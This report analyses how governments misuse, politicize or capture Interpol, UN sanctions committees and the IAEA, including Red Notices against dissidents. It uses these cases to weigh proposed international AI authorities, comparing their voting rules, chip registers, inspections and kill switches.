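# Capture and Abuse of International Enforcement Bodies: Evidence for the Design of a Global AI Authority

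## International enforcement bodies and how they are abused

International enforcement bodies are organisations that states use to name, inspect or punish those who break agreed rules, or to get other states to act against them. Examples include Interpol, which circulates police alerts; the United Nations Security Council's sanctions committees, which decide whose bank accounts governments must freeze; and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Governments have also used such bodies against exiled critics, rival states and people uninvolved in any dispute.

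Several proposals would create an international AI authority with power to monitor, restrict or stop the development of advanced AI, and their supporters look to existing bodies for models. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examined the IAEA and four other arms-control and export-control arrangements for lessons that an AI agreement could use. An authority that copies an existing structure also copies its weak points, which are easier to find in a body with decades of history than in one that has only been proposed.

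### Alerts, lists and findings

Most international enforcement bodies have no police or army. They issue alerts, lists or findings, and national governments act on them. For example, a border officer makes an arrest, or a bank freezes an account under its own country's law. Governments accept this arrangement because it lets them cooperate without handing over the use of force. It also splits responsibility. When someone complains, the body's officials can say they only passed on a request, and the border officer can say he only followed an international alert.

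Interpol (the International Criminal Police Organization) links the police of 196 countries. Each country runs a National Central Bureau, staffed by its own police, which exchanges requests and data with the other bureaus and with a General Secretariat in Lyon. The best-known request is the Red Notice, which asks all member countries to locate a person and provisionally arrest them pending extradition. According to Interpol's *Red Notices*, the requesting country must have an arrest warrant or court order, a task force of lawyers and police officers checks the request against Interpol's rules, and each country decides what legal value the notice has there. Each member has one vote in the General Assembly, which meets for about four days a year and elects a 13-member Executive Committee to direct Interpol between meetings. Governments supply nearly all the money. Interpol's *Our funding* reports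 revenue of 216 million euros in 2024, including 94 million from compulsory dues and 115 million from voluntary contributions, which donors can tie to particular activities.

The Security Council, the fifteen-member UN organ responsible for peace and security, can order sanctions under Article 41 of the UN Charter. For each set of sanctions, it generally creates a committree of the same fifteen states. The committee can add a person or company to its sanctions list (known as listing), and governments must then apply measures such as an asset freeze and a travel ban. Expert panels and monitoring teams help the committee track whether governments comply (Kapoor, *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees*, 2024). Only the five permanent members have a veto in the Council itself, but the committees decide by consensus, so any of the fifteen members can block a decision (Security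 Council Report, *Sanctions Committees*, 2006). The committees have no income of their own and depend on the UN's budget. In June 2026, the UN was severely short of cash because governments were paying their dues late (Global Issues, *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received*, 2026).

The IAEA was founded in 1957 and has about 180 member states. Some 800 inspectors carry out almost 3,000 field checks a year (Carlson and Tilemann, 2026, *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*). (The agency calls this system "safeguards", but that word also means protections against abuse, so "nuclear inspections" is clearer.) The inspectors' findings go to a 35-member Board of Governors. The outgoing Board designates 13 members of the next Board from countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the yearly General Conference of all member states elects the other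 22 for two-year terms. The Board also appoints the Director General, with the Conference's approval. If the Board concludes that a country has broken its commitments, it can refer the matter to the Security Council, which alone can impose sanctions. The regular budget for 2026 is 442.1 million euros, and 39% of the operating part pays for nuclear verification (IAEA, 2025, *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*). Members' dues follow an adapted UN scale, and the United States and China together owe 45% of the total.

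### Four kinds of abuse

A remedy for one kind of abuse of an international enforcement body can be useless against another. Critics tend to obscure the differences by calling any bad decision by one of these bodies "capture".

A member misuses an enforcement body when it uses a working procedure for an illegitimate end without controlling the body. In August 2024, police at the border between Albania and Greece arrested Veronika Tsepkalo, an opponent of the Belarusian president, and seized her car, which Belarus had reported to Interpol as stolen. Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world's most repressive regimes* describes the case, based on leaked Interpol documents that the French outlet investigated with the BBC. Belarus had no hold on Interpol's leadership, and Interpol had put the country under closer supervision for earlier abuse, but the database still treated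 the entry like any other stolen car.

An international body is politicized when its own decision-makers act for political advantage instead of following its rules. In September 1982, the IAEA's General Conference narrowly voted to reject the credentials of Israel's delegation, a year after Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq. Credentials are papers that show a delegate represents a government, and nobody disputed that the Israeli delegates represented theirs. The majority wanted to punish Israel, and the credentials vote was an available way to do so. The United States walked out and suspended its participation for some months.

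A body is captured when a state, bloc or industry gains lasting control of its decisions and uses that control against the purpose for which members founded the body. Interpol's predecessor, the International Criminal Police Commission, was based in Vienna. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Nazi officials took over the commission's leadership. Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the Reich's security police, became the commission's president in 1940, and its headquarters later moved to Berlin.

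Better screening of what members submit would have stopped the false report of a stolen car. It would not have helped in Berlin, because the screeners would have worked for Heydrich. Influence through funding is harder to classify. Carlson and Tilemann warn that voluntary funding can give donors disproportionate influence over the IAEA's priorities, but a donor who pushes one programme ahead of another has not captured the agency. Capture would require lasting control that turns the agency against its purpose.

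Domination means being subject to a power that can interfere at will, whether or not it does. The idea comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, whose *Republicanism* (1997) revived a Roman conception of freedom. Pettit gives the example of a slave whose kindly master never hinders him. He argues that the slave is unfree because the master could interfere at any time, so the slave must keep him in good humour. The more common modern view, that people are free so long as nobody interferes with them, has to count this slave as free. On Pettit's account, a law can also restrain people without dominating them, provided they control those who make it and can effectively contest it.

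Suppose a sanctions committee can freeze anyone's assets without giving reasons or hearing appeals, and in fifty years it lists only people who really did finance terrorism. It has wronged nobody, but every charity in the world keeps its money only because the committee's members go on choosing well, and a prudent charity will take care not to offend them. A count of abuses would be zero and would miss this dependence. Choosing better members would not remove it, since these members already behave perfectly. The remedy would have to be a limit that they cannot set aside, such as a review that somebody else controls.

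During talks on the IAEA's draft statute in March 1956, India's delegate warned that a few industrially advanced countries were likely to dominate the agency's Board and so produce "in the atomic age a colonial situation". *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of how governments divided up the Board's seats, quotes the remark. The agency did not yet exist, so India was objecting to who would hold power in it rather than to its conduct.

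Without an enforcement body, weak countries are directly exposed to strong ones, and any body strong enough to restrain a powerful state will have power that the state would rather not face. These points answer people who treat domination as a reason to have no enforcement body. They don't show that Pettit's standard is too high, because he asked whether those subject to a power control it. His account leaves it difficult to say who those subjects are. For example, a dissident has no vote in the organisation that circulates their government's request for their arrest, although the government does.

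### Wrongful action and paralysis

Enforcement bodies fail either by harming someone they should not (wrongful action) or by not acting when they should (paralysis).

In July 2021, Moroccan authorities in Casablanca detained Idris Hasan, a Uyghur who had left China in 2012, on a Red Notice that China had requested. He was on his way to Amsterdam, where he hoped to claim asylum. Interpol cancelled the notice in August, but Hasan told Tatlow (2026), in *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'*, that he still spent 43 months in jail, until 2025. The cancellation barely helped him because only Morocco could release him.

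Voting rules often cause paralysis. In the sanctions committees, a single member can stop a decision by placing a hold on it, often without giving public reasons. Many decisions go through a "no objection" procedure, in which the chair circulates a proposal and it passes unless a member objects in writing by a deadline.

Members can also paralyse a body by withholding money. In June 2026 the IAEA's Director General told the Board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. According to the EU's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026), a statement to the same meeting, more than half of the members had not paid their dues, including some of the largest contributors. The agency's only sanction is to withdraw the vote of a member more than two years in arrears, so a large contributor can withhold money for a long time without penalty. Carlson and Tilemann, in a column urging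 prompt payment, call the American and Chinese delays "bullying behaviour". Late payment on this scale could have slowed inspections without a vote, whether or not either government intended it to.

Safeguards against wrongful action tend to make wrongful inaction more likely, and vice versa. If fifteen states must agree before a name goes on a list, a single state cannot list an innocent person out of a grudge, but it can block the listing of an arms smuggler it favours. How much of each error to accept depends on what the body controls. A Red Notice that never goes out may leave one fugitive at large, whereas an unreported weapons programme endangers whole cities. But reducing one error does not always increase the other. Sandra Grossman, a lawyer in Washington, told Tatlow that Interpol is slow because it underfunds, or gives low priority to, the offices that check notices for abuse. If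 she is right, the same shortage lets bad notices out and keeps them in circulation, and more money for reviewers would reduce wrongful action without blocking genuine requests.

### The limits of case evidence

Cases are good evidence that a method of abuse exists and of how each step worked, but they don't reliably show how often governments use it.

Abusers hide what they do, and the bodies keep much of their own record confidential. Disclose reported that fewer than 10% of the roughly 86,000 Red Notices in circulation are public. Interpol declines to say which countries issued them. A spokesperson told Tatlow that the organisation's data rules forbid publishing figures by country, and that confidentiality about measures against members who break the rules "avoids potential politicization". This concern has some merit, since a government that Interpol shames in public may stop sharing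 files on real criminals. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking even basic facts. Charlie Magri, a former Interpol employee who now practises law in the field, could tell Tatlow only that Interpol may have partly lifted its restrictions on Russia. Disclose, working from the leaked papers, reported that Interpol had lifted them.

Leaks of this sort fill some of the gap, but leakers chose which files to take and reporters chose which to pursue, so a country missing from the story may be innocent or may merely be missing from the files. Disclose's ranking of countries by Red Notices in circulation, with Russia well ahead in September 2024, counts all notices, proper and improper, so it does not rank countries by abuse.

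The number of overturned cases does not show how often Interpol's system is abused. In 2024, at least 322 people won the removal of their files from the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files (CCF), the independent office that hears complaints from people named in Interpol's data. That is equivalent to less than 0.4% of the 86,000 notices, but the figure probably misses many abusive ones, because many people learn of a notice only when police stop them, and some who do know cannot afford a lawyer. In the same year, the CCF reviewed 194 files linked to Russia and found that close to half failed Interpol's standards. Those files came largely from people who thought a complaint worth making, so they may not be representative. Applications for deletion rose fivefold in ten years, which may reflect more abuse or more lawyers who know how to apply.

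The choice of what to study has the opposite effect. The IAEA carries out almost 3,000 field checks a year, but those in Iran draw most of the attention. Wasil and colleagues, like most people who write about such bodies, looked for a case of suspected violation in each of the five arrangements they studied. That is a sensible way to learn how a body copes under strain, but it misses cases that nobody records, such as a government that never began a secret programme because it expected inspectors to find it, or a police chief who never sent a false request because he expected a refusal. A body with few known scandals may therefore have strong protections, good luck, or no journalists watching it.

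## What an international AI authority could do

No international body can yet inspect a data centre or stop a company from training an AI model. Several proposals for an AI authority would give it more direct control than Interpol or the UN sanctions committees have, including a way to switch off computer chips remotely. The proposals differ widely on who would command the authority.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

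*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would postpone artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task), possibly for decades. All four authors work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California, which holds that superintelligence would kill everyone if anybody built it with anything like current methods. They describe most of their numbers as guesses and accept that governments do not yet have the will to sign.

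The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would create an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body to do the daily work. The Council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto any decision of the Technical Body. The Council would also appoint the body's Director-General for four years, with the power to recall them, and could amend the treaty. Other countries could recommend amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them, so two governments could change other countries' obligations without their agreement. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without these two countries and that a small Council can react faster. They allow for more members later.

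The main limit would apply to training, the process that builds a model by adjusting it to fit huge amounts of data. Training is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that much for its R1 model. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit the training code in advance, give officials supervised access to the data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, either of whom could refuse. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a model in this range would therefore need permission from two foreign governments. Runs below 10²² FLOP, about a week's work for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, would need no approval.

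The Director-General can change these thresholds immediately, for up to thirty days, if waiting would create a security risk. One official could make a lawful project unlawful overnight, unless the United States or China objected. The draft's definitions also include a presumption of guilt, under which unauthorised AI development that breaks the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". That charge can justify military force.

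To enforce the limits, the Technical Body has to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities. It would also submit a register of the chips' locations and serial numbers, updated every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips but could not move them without approval. Sales to countries outside the agreement would face a presumption of denial. A member could buy chip-making equipment only with the Council's consensus, so either power could hold back another country's chip industry.

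Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing by using cameras, measuring power and network traffic, or rerunning computations that an operator has declared. The agreement would also let the Council disable chips remotely if it cannot verify compliance. Many businesses rent chips in data centres they don't own, so a shutdown could hurt customers with no part in the dispute. Military and intelligence facilities might get less intrusive inspections. Scher and colleagues think this would make the agreement easier to accept, but concede that unequal treatment could look unfair.

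The treaty would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, better AI chips, and ways of training outside monitored facilities. These controls have a precedent in American law, which since 1946 has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created. Members could not fund, teach or publish research that the Technical Body prohibits, and the body could change what it prohibits. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors inside organisations, and the body could track where former AI researchers work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 AI researchers. In a footnote, they suggest that governments might extend the law on crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence at humanity's expense.

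The Technical Body must pass all the information it receives or produces, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. The drafters expect each government to insist on doing its own analysis, because neither would trust the other. The same rule would give both governments files on thousands of foreign scientists. As some protection, members must offer asylum to whistleblowers, and a country faces at most twenty challenge inspections a year, in which inspectors it has approved visit a suspected site at 24 hours' notice.

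A country that breaks the rules may face extra monitoring, the loss of its chips or a call for sanctions. If there is credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence, the treaty also lets any member take "Protective Actions" against members or non-members, including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. Force must be a last resort except in emergencies, the attacker must publish its reasons, and no member may use force to take territory or change a regime. The other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews each action only after it has begun and needs consensus to condemn it, so either power could block condemnation of its own strikes.

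### The same powers under a wider council

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, wrote that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need something like an IAEA, able to inspect systems and restrict their use. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the companion site of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes such a body in detail. The treaty's limits on training and chips are nearly the same as those in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement, but the body it would create is structured much more like the IAEA.

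A conference of all members, with one vote each, sets policy and the budget. It elects ten of the fifteen members of an executive council. The other five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, who have no veto on this council. A majority can order a challenge inspection, and two-thirds can appoint or dismiss the Director-General. All members pay dues on a scale based on the UN's.

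The two drafts treat information in opposite ways. The agency in If Anyone Builds It would keep the details of a declared training run confidential unless it found a violation, and would then give every member enough information to judge the matter. It would have thirty days to answer a request to train a model, and a request it did not answer in time would be approved. It could extend that deadline repeatedly, though a government could appeal against excessive delay. The agreement run by Washington and Beijing has neither protection, so much of the danger in these powers depends on how the treaty is written.

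Comparisons with the IAEA understate the power of an AI agency that licenses individual projects. The IAEA inspects reactors but does not decide whether a country may build one. A hostile majority at the AI agency could hurt a rival by refusing its applications, whereas at the IAEA it would need at least a finding of wrongdoing.

### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose regulation of civilian AI meets international standards, leaving governments to regulate their own companies. Its models include the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well countries supervise their airlines, and the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Certified countries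 would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to them.

This body would need much less sensitive information, since it would have to learn how a country's regulator works but would have little need to see a company's training code or interview its staff. It also could not switch anything off. The drawback is that its one sanction falls on everyone in a country, so a careful company would lose its export markets if its government failed the audit or if other members wanted that government to fail. The plan does not cover military AI, which includes some of the projects that governments fear most.

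### A joint project with American control

The first three proposals would restrict AI that others build, while Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that its author calls work in progress, proposes an organisation to build AGI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The organisation would be modelled on Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded in 1964 under American leadership, in which members' votes depended on their investment.

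Under Forethought's proposal, the founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to later members, including companies, though companies would get no votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, although the treaty text in the note's appendix leaves out the second condition. Forethought calls the small membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but accepts it as perhaps the only feasible way to put some international control over AGI.

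Members would need the organisation's approval to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP. Countries that stay below that limit and do not attack members would be in good standing, and would receive a share of the profits and access to some models. Other countries would lose all AI-related trade. Deciding who is in good standing would be a major decision, so the United States could not by itself expel a country from the AI economy, but it could keep one out.

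Forethought worries that the United States might seize the organisation, because it would own the most powerful AI in the world. Half of the computing power would be in the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders. These safeguards could work even if the United States ignored a vote. But if one government can use a kill switch alone, any founder with a grievance could stop the project.

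| Proposal | Who decides | Data it collects | Whom it can act against | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: treaty to halt superintelligence | United States and China by consensus, each with a veto | Chip registers, training code and data, interviews with researchers, intelligence from members | Members, outsiders, companies, researchers | Refusing training runs, disabling chips, sanctions, sabotage and strikes by members |
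| If Anyone Builds It: IAEA-style agency | Fifteen-member council, mostly by majority | Chip registers, training code, supervised access to training data | Members and their companies; outsiders through chip sales | Refusing or pausing training runs, challenge inspections, protective actions by members |
| Trager and colleagues: certification | An organisation of states | Evidence on national rules and regulators | Whole countries | Trade restrictions by certified countries |
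| Forethought: joint AGI project | Investors, with 52% of votes for the United States | Records of large training runs; its own models | Members, and countries not in good standing | Refusing large training runs, exclusion from AI trade and models, kill switches in its own data centres |

### The debate in late 2026

Diplomats at the United Nations were still discussing something much weaker than any of these designs. The UN had two new bodies for AI, a scientific panel that assesses the evidence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country has a voice. Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the Dialogue first met in Geneva in July, where the Secretary-General, António Guterres, appealed for worldwide controls on AI.

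Pressure to regulate AI rose in September, after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned with a warning about human extinction. In a letter carried by Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026), Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wrote that self-regulation by AI companies was "nowhere near sufficient". Two days later, a diplomat running to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general called for governments to regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons (Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026) also reports her warning that a third world war would involve AI. The nuclear comparison can support very different plans, because the nuclear rules let five states keep their weapons while inspectors check the others.

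*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) made a similar appeal the next day, citing nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments have managed before. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors verify that countries destroy their chemical weapons stocks. The Elders, a group of former leaders that includes Robinson, had called for an international AI safety body in May 2023.

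At the General Assembly the following week, Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human control, and Guterres asked in his farewell address for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. These events appear in Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants much stricter rules. Most of the proposals in this section need American participation, especially the two that would give Washington the most power.

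On 24 November Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and on ways to verify risks, with "credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He wanted a framework within a year (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). As he was about to leave office, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues argued in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026) that the choice of his successor would be critical for AI governance.

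A more ambitious UN plan, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), circulated in the same month. It first appeared in Beijing a year earlier, and its writers come mainly from Chinese institutions, with some foreign contributors. It recommends a UN platform with "necessary implementation and oversight authority" and a mandate from the General Assembly, where every country has one vote. Its proposed mechanisms include emergency protocols for suspending risky experiments, halting the deployment of models and freezing financial flows. The entry on these protocols cites the World Health Organization's Emergency Committee as a model, but that committee only advises the organisation's Director-General, whose recommendations governments may ignore. A power to freeze money would be closer to UN sanctions, and the entry does not specify who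 would order a freeze.

### One authority, several or none

Supporters of a strong authority argue that weaker arrangements would fail because superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years. Voluntary chip reporting would not reassure either government, since each would assume the other was hiding chips.

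The main reason to control research is that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. After five years, a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁶ ÷ 3⁵, or about 4 × 10²³, which is below the treaty's ban. A fixed limit on chips would stop working unless research also slowed or inspectors went after ever smaller computers. Delay makes control harder, because once models can do much of the work of AI research themselves, an authority would have to watch how people use them as well as how companies train them. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously that capable, but models have improved a great deal since.

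Whether these powers are justified depends on how likely superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe. A reader who accepts the estimate of at least a 10% chance of extinction has reason to tolerate a lot of abuse by an effective authority. At a much lower probability, the same powers become hard to justify. The authority would probably have to start operating before anyone could settle how likely a catastrophe is.

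Opponents can argue that an international authority with a monopoly on advanced AI might leave no outside power able to correct it. When Nazi officials took over Interpol's predecessor, other governments regained control only after Germany lost the war. The American economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that free countries help to undermine totalitarian regimes abroad by showing people an alternative, and that a world government would remove this pressure. The authority would also justify its actions by a danger that ordinary people could not check, since the evidence would be classified intelligence and secret code.

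Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty's monitoring could serve authoritarian ends, but answer that without it a private company will probably build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control. This is a serious reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. It is weaker for people who expect slower progress or think national regulation could prevent such a monopoly, because they see a much less dangerous alternative to the authority. Forethought favours an international project to build advanced AI, but one of its main hesitations is that the project could concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. This objection applies less to a treaty that forbids advanced AI. Someone who captured the body enforcing the treaty could shut down other people's computers and spy on researchers, but would not gain a superintelligence.

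A third group would divide the work among several bodies. Nuclear weapons are already governed this way: the IAEA inspects, the Security Council decides on sanctions, supplier countries coordinate export controls, and Washington and Moscow have separately negotiated limits on their arsenals. Scher and colleagues expect that separate agreements would probably cover different parts of their draft. For AI, one body could assess the science, another could certify national regulators, and a third could inspect large data centres without any power to punish. Someone who captured the inspectorate could produce false findings but would still have to persuade a separate body to act on them. Members could also leave a corrupted certifier without giving up inspections.

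*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, uses the history of other international regimes to compare centralised and fragmented governance. It finds that a single body can be more efficient and carry more political weight, but may also be slow and brittle, and that locking in a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. The World Internet Conference sees fragmentation as a problem in itself, with rival blocs writing incompatible rules. If the treaty's drafters are right about superintelligence, gaps between bodies are especially dangerous, because a developer needs to find only one gap once.

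Dividing inspection, certification and sanctions among three bodies protects people only if different governments control them. If the United States and China each had a veto in all three, a dissident researcher would gain little from the separation. It would give more protection if each body had different members and its own funding, and if the inspectorate could refuse to share its files with the others.

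## Wanted notices and the pursuit of critics abroad

Interpol depends on member governments to accuse people honestly. Its staff check each request's paperwork and political background but do not investigate the alleged crime, so a government can often get a critic arrested abroad by charging them with fraud. Internal files that a whistleblower leaked to Disclose and the BBC, which reported on them in January 2026, show how governments did this and also used parts of Interpol's system that its staff check less closely.

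### From a police request to an extradition hearing

In October 2023, Serbian border police detained Andrei Hnyot, a Belarusian filmmaker, on a Red Notice that Belarus had requested, accusing him of tax evasion. Hnyot had joined the mass protests after Belarus's fraudulent 2020 presidential election and then fled the country. Serbia held him for a year. *Repression Through Interpol* (Jacqueline Jahnel and Ben Keith, Verfassungsblog, 2026) describes his arrest as part of a pattern. Keith is a London lawyer who works on Interpol cases.

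A country requests a Red Notice through its National Central Bureau. Under Interpol's (2023) data-processing rules, the person must be wanted for a serious ordinary crime with a maximum sentence of at least two years, or have been sentenced to at least six months. Family matters, most private disputes and offences over contested cultural norms do not qualify, although headquarters can make exceptions for requests it considers especially important. The bureau must identify the person, summarise the alleged crime, and cite the charge, the law and an arrest warrant. It should attach a copy of the warrant "whenever possible", so headquarters may never see it.

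The paperwork behind a wanted notice comes from the government making the accusation. If that government controls its prosecutors and judges, it can issue a real warrant for a crime that never happened, and nothing in the documents will look wrong.

Interpol's Notices and Diffusions Task Force, set up in 2016, then reviews the request. Article 3 of Interpol's constitution forbids any activity of a "political, military, religious or racial character", and Article 2 requires the organisation to work in the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. According to Interpol's *Compliance and review*, the task force screens every request and looks more closely at any that raise doubts, for example because software flagged them or because reviewers know that power recently changed hands in the country. Reviewers consider whether the person is a refugee or a political activist, and can ask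 other countries whether they have already refused extradition.

Many cases mix politics and crime, so reviewers must decide which predominates. Interpol's *Repository of Practice* (2024), a guide to how it applies the two articles, gives examples. Interpol would usually refuse a notice for someone accused of treason for passing on military secrets. It would usually accept one for a person charged with "undermining State security" who had helped to bomb a religious site and kill civilians, but refuse one for an opposition leader charged with "causing mass riots" whose group had demonstrated after a contested election.

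Keith and Jahnel therefore go too far when they write that Interpol does not evaluate political context. The more important limit is that Interpol does not weigh evidence or assess guilt. It has good reasons not to, since its staff cannot question witnesses in 196 countries and courts are responsible for deciding guilt. It also issued 15,548 Red Notices in 2024, or about sixty per working day, according to Red Notice Monitor, a blog that Keith edits with fellow lawyer Rhys Davies. But a reviewer who does not weigh evidence cannot tell an invented fraud from a real one if the police have written a competent summary.

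Screening works best when the target is well known. Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol* reports that Interpol headquarters blocked fourteen Russian requests between January and April 2024. Seven were for judges and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin a year earlier. Any reviewer would have noticed those names, but a filmmaker charged with tax evasion is much harder to spot. Refugee status would alert a reviewer, but many people claim asylum only after police have stopped them, as Hnyot did.

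Belarus has exploited this weakness. In recordings leaked in 2021, senior Belarusian officials, including staff of the Minsk bureau, discussed how to hide political cases behind ordinary charges. Keith and Jahnel report that tax evasion, fraud and property offences are common choices. Tajikistan uses terrorism charges, including against Muslims with no links to armed groups, according to Disclose's *Interpol Files* (2026). Interpol's members have narrowed Article 3 over the decades, partly so that terrorists could not escape by claiming a political cause. In 2004, they endorsed cooperation on charges of belonging to a terrorist organisation, which a government can bring without alleging any attack.

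Once the task force approves a Red Notice, Interpol tells the police of every member country the same day, and many copy it into their own databases. A claim by the Minsk police then reaches a Serbian border officer under Interpol's name. The officer's country should check that the information is still accurate before detaining anyone, but police may make the arrest first if national law allows it. The check must include asking the bureau that entered the data, which in Hnyot's case was Minsk. Tatlow reports that in November 2026, Keith and Davies asked Interpol to require a clear basis in domestic law for every such arrest.

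The extradition hearing is often the first time anyone independent of both police forces examines the case. Courts in the European Union consistently refuse to send people to Belarus, but the refusal comes late. Valiantsin Vlasik, a Belarusian with a humanitarian visa for Poland, spent six months in pre-trial detention after police stopped him at the Hungarian border over alleged financial crimes.

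A person who defeats an extradition request in court can still be arrested in another country. Interpol considers why a country refused extradition and tells other members about the refusal, but does not treat it as proof that the case is political. If Interpol deletes the notice, it informs all the bureaus within about a day, but copies can remain in national databases until someone removes them. The requesting government can also keep pursuing the person through direct contacts with other police forces.

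### What the figures show about abuse

In late September 2024, Russia had 4,817 Red Notices in circulation, Peru 4,457 and Tajikistan 3,493, according to JURIST's summary of the reporting, *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents*. China ranked seventh and Turkey ninth, and Disclose classed 21 of the top thirty countries as non-democratic. The worldwide total of about 86,000 came from Interpol's press office, not the leaked files.

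These totals include legitimate notices. Peru had nearly as many as Russia, but the lawyers Tatlow interviewed named China, Russia, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and Turkey as sources of politically motivated ones. Tajikistan's total stands out most because the country has only about ten million people. It had roughly 330 notices per million, compared with about 130 for Peru and just over 30 for Russia. Some of Tajikistan's total may reflect the many Tajiks who work abroad, where their own police cannot arrest them.

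The other prominent figure is the 2,462 Red Notices and diffusions that the task force rejected or cancelled in 2024, up 54% from 1,598 the year before. (A diffusion is a request that one country's police send directly to countries they choose.) Red Notice Monitor breaks the total down by reason:

| Reason | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Political, military, religious or racial character (Article 3) | 194 | 8% |
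| Human rights | 111 | 5% |
| Other, such as missing documents or too minor a crime | 2,157 | 88% |

The 305 cases in the first two rows equal about 2% of the 15,548 Red Notices issued that year, but that percentage is not the rate of abuse. The 305 include diffusions and older notices that the task force cancelled on review, while the 15,548 do not. The count would also rise if Interpol hired more reviewers and fall if governments got better at disguising their cases. Some of the "other" refusals may be political too, because a reviewer can reject a summary that gives too little detail without asking why the government sent it.

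Red Notice Monitor also notes that the 2,462 rejections nearly match the 2,411 cases the CCF processed that year, and concludes that the problems persist after the first check. The match means little, because the CCF's figure covers all its cases and people won deletion in only some of them. The conclusion may still be right, because at least 322 people won deletion. Much of the published analysis comes from a few lawyers, including Keith, Charlie Magri and Sandra Grossman, who represent people named in notices. They know the system very well, but they mostly see the cases that went wrong.

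Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, documented 11 incidents in 2025 in which governments used Red Notices or diffusions to pursue critics. Red Notice Monitor reports that Freedom House named Egypt, Kuwait and Turkmenistan. The true number of incidents is probably much higher, because Freedom House counts only cases it can document. Peters & Peters' *INTERPOL abuse identified in latest Freedom House report* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the count misses unpublished diffusions and indirect harm such as travel restrictions.

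The best way to estimate the share of notices that break the rules would be for outside lawyers to examine a random sample. About 400 files would be enough for an estimate within five percentage points. The lawyers would still miss well-disguised cases unless they could also investigate the alleged crimes.

### Channels with fewer checks

Headquarters reviews a Red Notice before other countries can see it. Most other channels are less protected:

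| Channel | Who receives it | When headquarters checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Red Notice | All member countries | Before members can see it |
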